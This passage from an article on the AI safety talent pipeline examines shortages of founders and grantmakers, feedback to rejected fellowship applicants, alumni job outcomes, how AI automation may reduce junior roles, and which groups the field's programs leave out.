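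If 10 percent of MATS alumni really have co-founded something, enough people are willing to try, but the field may still be short of founders whom funders trust with a large project. MATS added a Founding & Field-Building track in autumn 2026, and Kairos plans to open an incubator in early 2027, mainly for nontechnical projects.

Grantmakers are scarce too. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It often hired fewer people than it had planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people applied. When a good candidate declined an offer, it usually hired nobody in their place, which delayed the grants by another year.

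One reader, who has made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. That fund hires people for only a month or two, and they give away millions. The reader named five organizations that could each use another $10 million. The reader had also stopped urging friends to apply for such jobs, because so many able people put in a lot of effort and were turned down.

Coefficient Giving replied that answering applications is the easier part of its work. Its staff increasingly look for something nobody is doing, design an organization to do it, and then search for a founder. This takes far more time per dollar than answering applications, so the shortage of founders makes the shortage of grantmakers worse. Coefficient Giving also conceded that it can only take on so many beginners before it needs more managers. MATS's interviewees described the same limit, which more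 applications won't remove.

### What rejected applicants are told

Someone who collected rejection letters from more than 20 programs and employers found that almost all of them advised applicants to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot's courses. This advice helps beginners, but not people who have already taken the courses and keep being told the same thing.

Some programs treat rejected applicants better. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach. MATS gave an applicant who reached its third stage long comments on their test, although a language model wrote many of them. Horizon invites the best people it rejects from its Career Accelerator to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses.

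In the 2024 MATS survey, 54 percent of alumni had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. One alumnus had been applying for years to every safety job that fit their circumstances and had begun to doubt they could make a difference. About 11 percent of the people in the LinkedIn data went on to another fellowship. For ERA, the figure was 20 percent. Another fellowship can be sensible training, since three months is a short time to change careers, but some of these people had probably looked for a job first.

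Habryka sees a danger to the field as well as to the applicants, because people who believe they deserved a place may learn to imitate what selectors want, which makes every application less informative. He recommends telling people as early as possible if they are unlikely to succeed. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards. But selectors may not notice this kind of pressure, because it makes weak applications look strong.

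### If AI does more of the research

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years. AI agents were already writing entire features at some companies. Senior engineers noticed when this code was badly designed, but juniors often accepted it, and somebody then had to rewrite it. Most of the technical organizations also expected "connectors", who come up with new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Kidd predicted that managers would become the most sought-after group even sooner.

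If they are right, the pipeline is training too many people for the jobs that will disappear first. Coefficient Giving wrote in May 2026 that many employees of the leading AI companies expected AI research to be fully automated within a year or two, which would leave even less time to adjust. Kairos trains generalists partly because it thinks AI may take over safety research sooner than most other work.

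Employers' forecasts of their own hiring can be wrong, and MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up. Young people also have one advantage, since they have often spent more time with the newest AI tools than people in established jobs. Today's senior researchers learned to judge other people's experiments by running their own. A funder that stops paying to train juniors saves money now, but if automation takes longer than expected, the field will have even fewer supervisors in five years than today.

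### Who was left out

The median MATS fellow is 27. One in five has no bachelor's degree, and the oldest in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60. Staff in the eight interviews about generalists said the field is short of people who have worked in business, government or established charities. They also suspected that managers who have spent their careers in AI safety don't know how to evaluate that kind of experience. One organization had hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety but learned enough within weeks and made the organization much more efficient.

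Some people think experienced workers face too much pressure to move into AI. A commenter on Bergal's post said they had met dozens of people in other worthwhile careers who felt pushed toward AI regardless of their skills, and asked why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should switch. Another commenter replied that not everyone should, but said they knew two doctors with public health backgrounds who now did exceptional work on AI risk. Programs could help people decide by specifying who they don't need as clearly as who they do.

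Location and university also matter. Coefficient Giving named four colleagues to show that it hires grantmakers early in their careers, and a reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Kidd advised exceptionally talented people to go to the Bay Area or London. MATS now lets some fellows work remotely, and SPAR is entirely remote, but Kairos pays its staff more if they live in one of a few expensive cities. People elsewhere can get the training more easily than the contacts, which matter a great deal when employers hire through recommendations.

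It is harder to tell how far the pipeline excludes people with other views of AI risk. Kidd said MATS had plenty of room for someone who doesn't expect human-level AI until 2063, because AI might soon do decades of slow research quickly. But some employers put commitment to the mission first when they hire, and the interviewers found that managers can mistake a lack of background knowledge for a lack of commitment. One MATS applicant, who had no PhD and couldn't code, wanted to spend the program thinking about the nature of intelligence, but most mentors seemed to want someone to test a particular hypothesis.

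Coefficient Giving is funding efforts to address some of this. Its $50 million for Kairos will help pay for workshops for mid-career people and for narrower audiences, and Kairos says Bergal's team substantially shaped the plans. Bergal has also asked for proposals for mid-career programs in the Bay Area and for workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics. She wants more events like The Curve, a conference that brings together people on opposing sides of the AI debate. Her list doesn't include paying skeptics to do research, although in 2025 the team said it was looking for critics as well as grantees.
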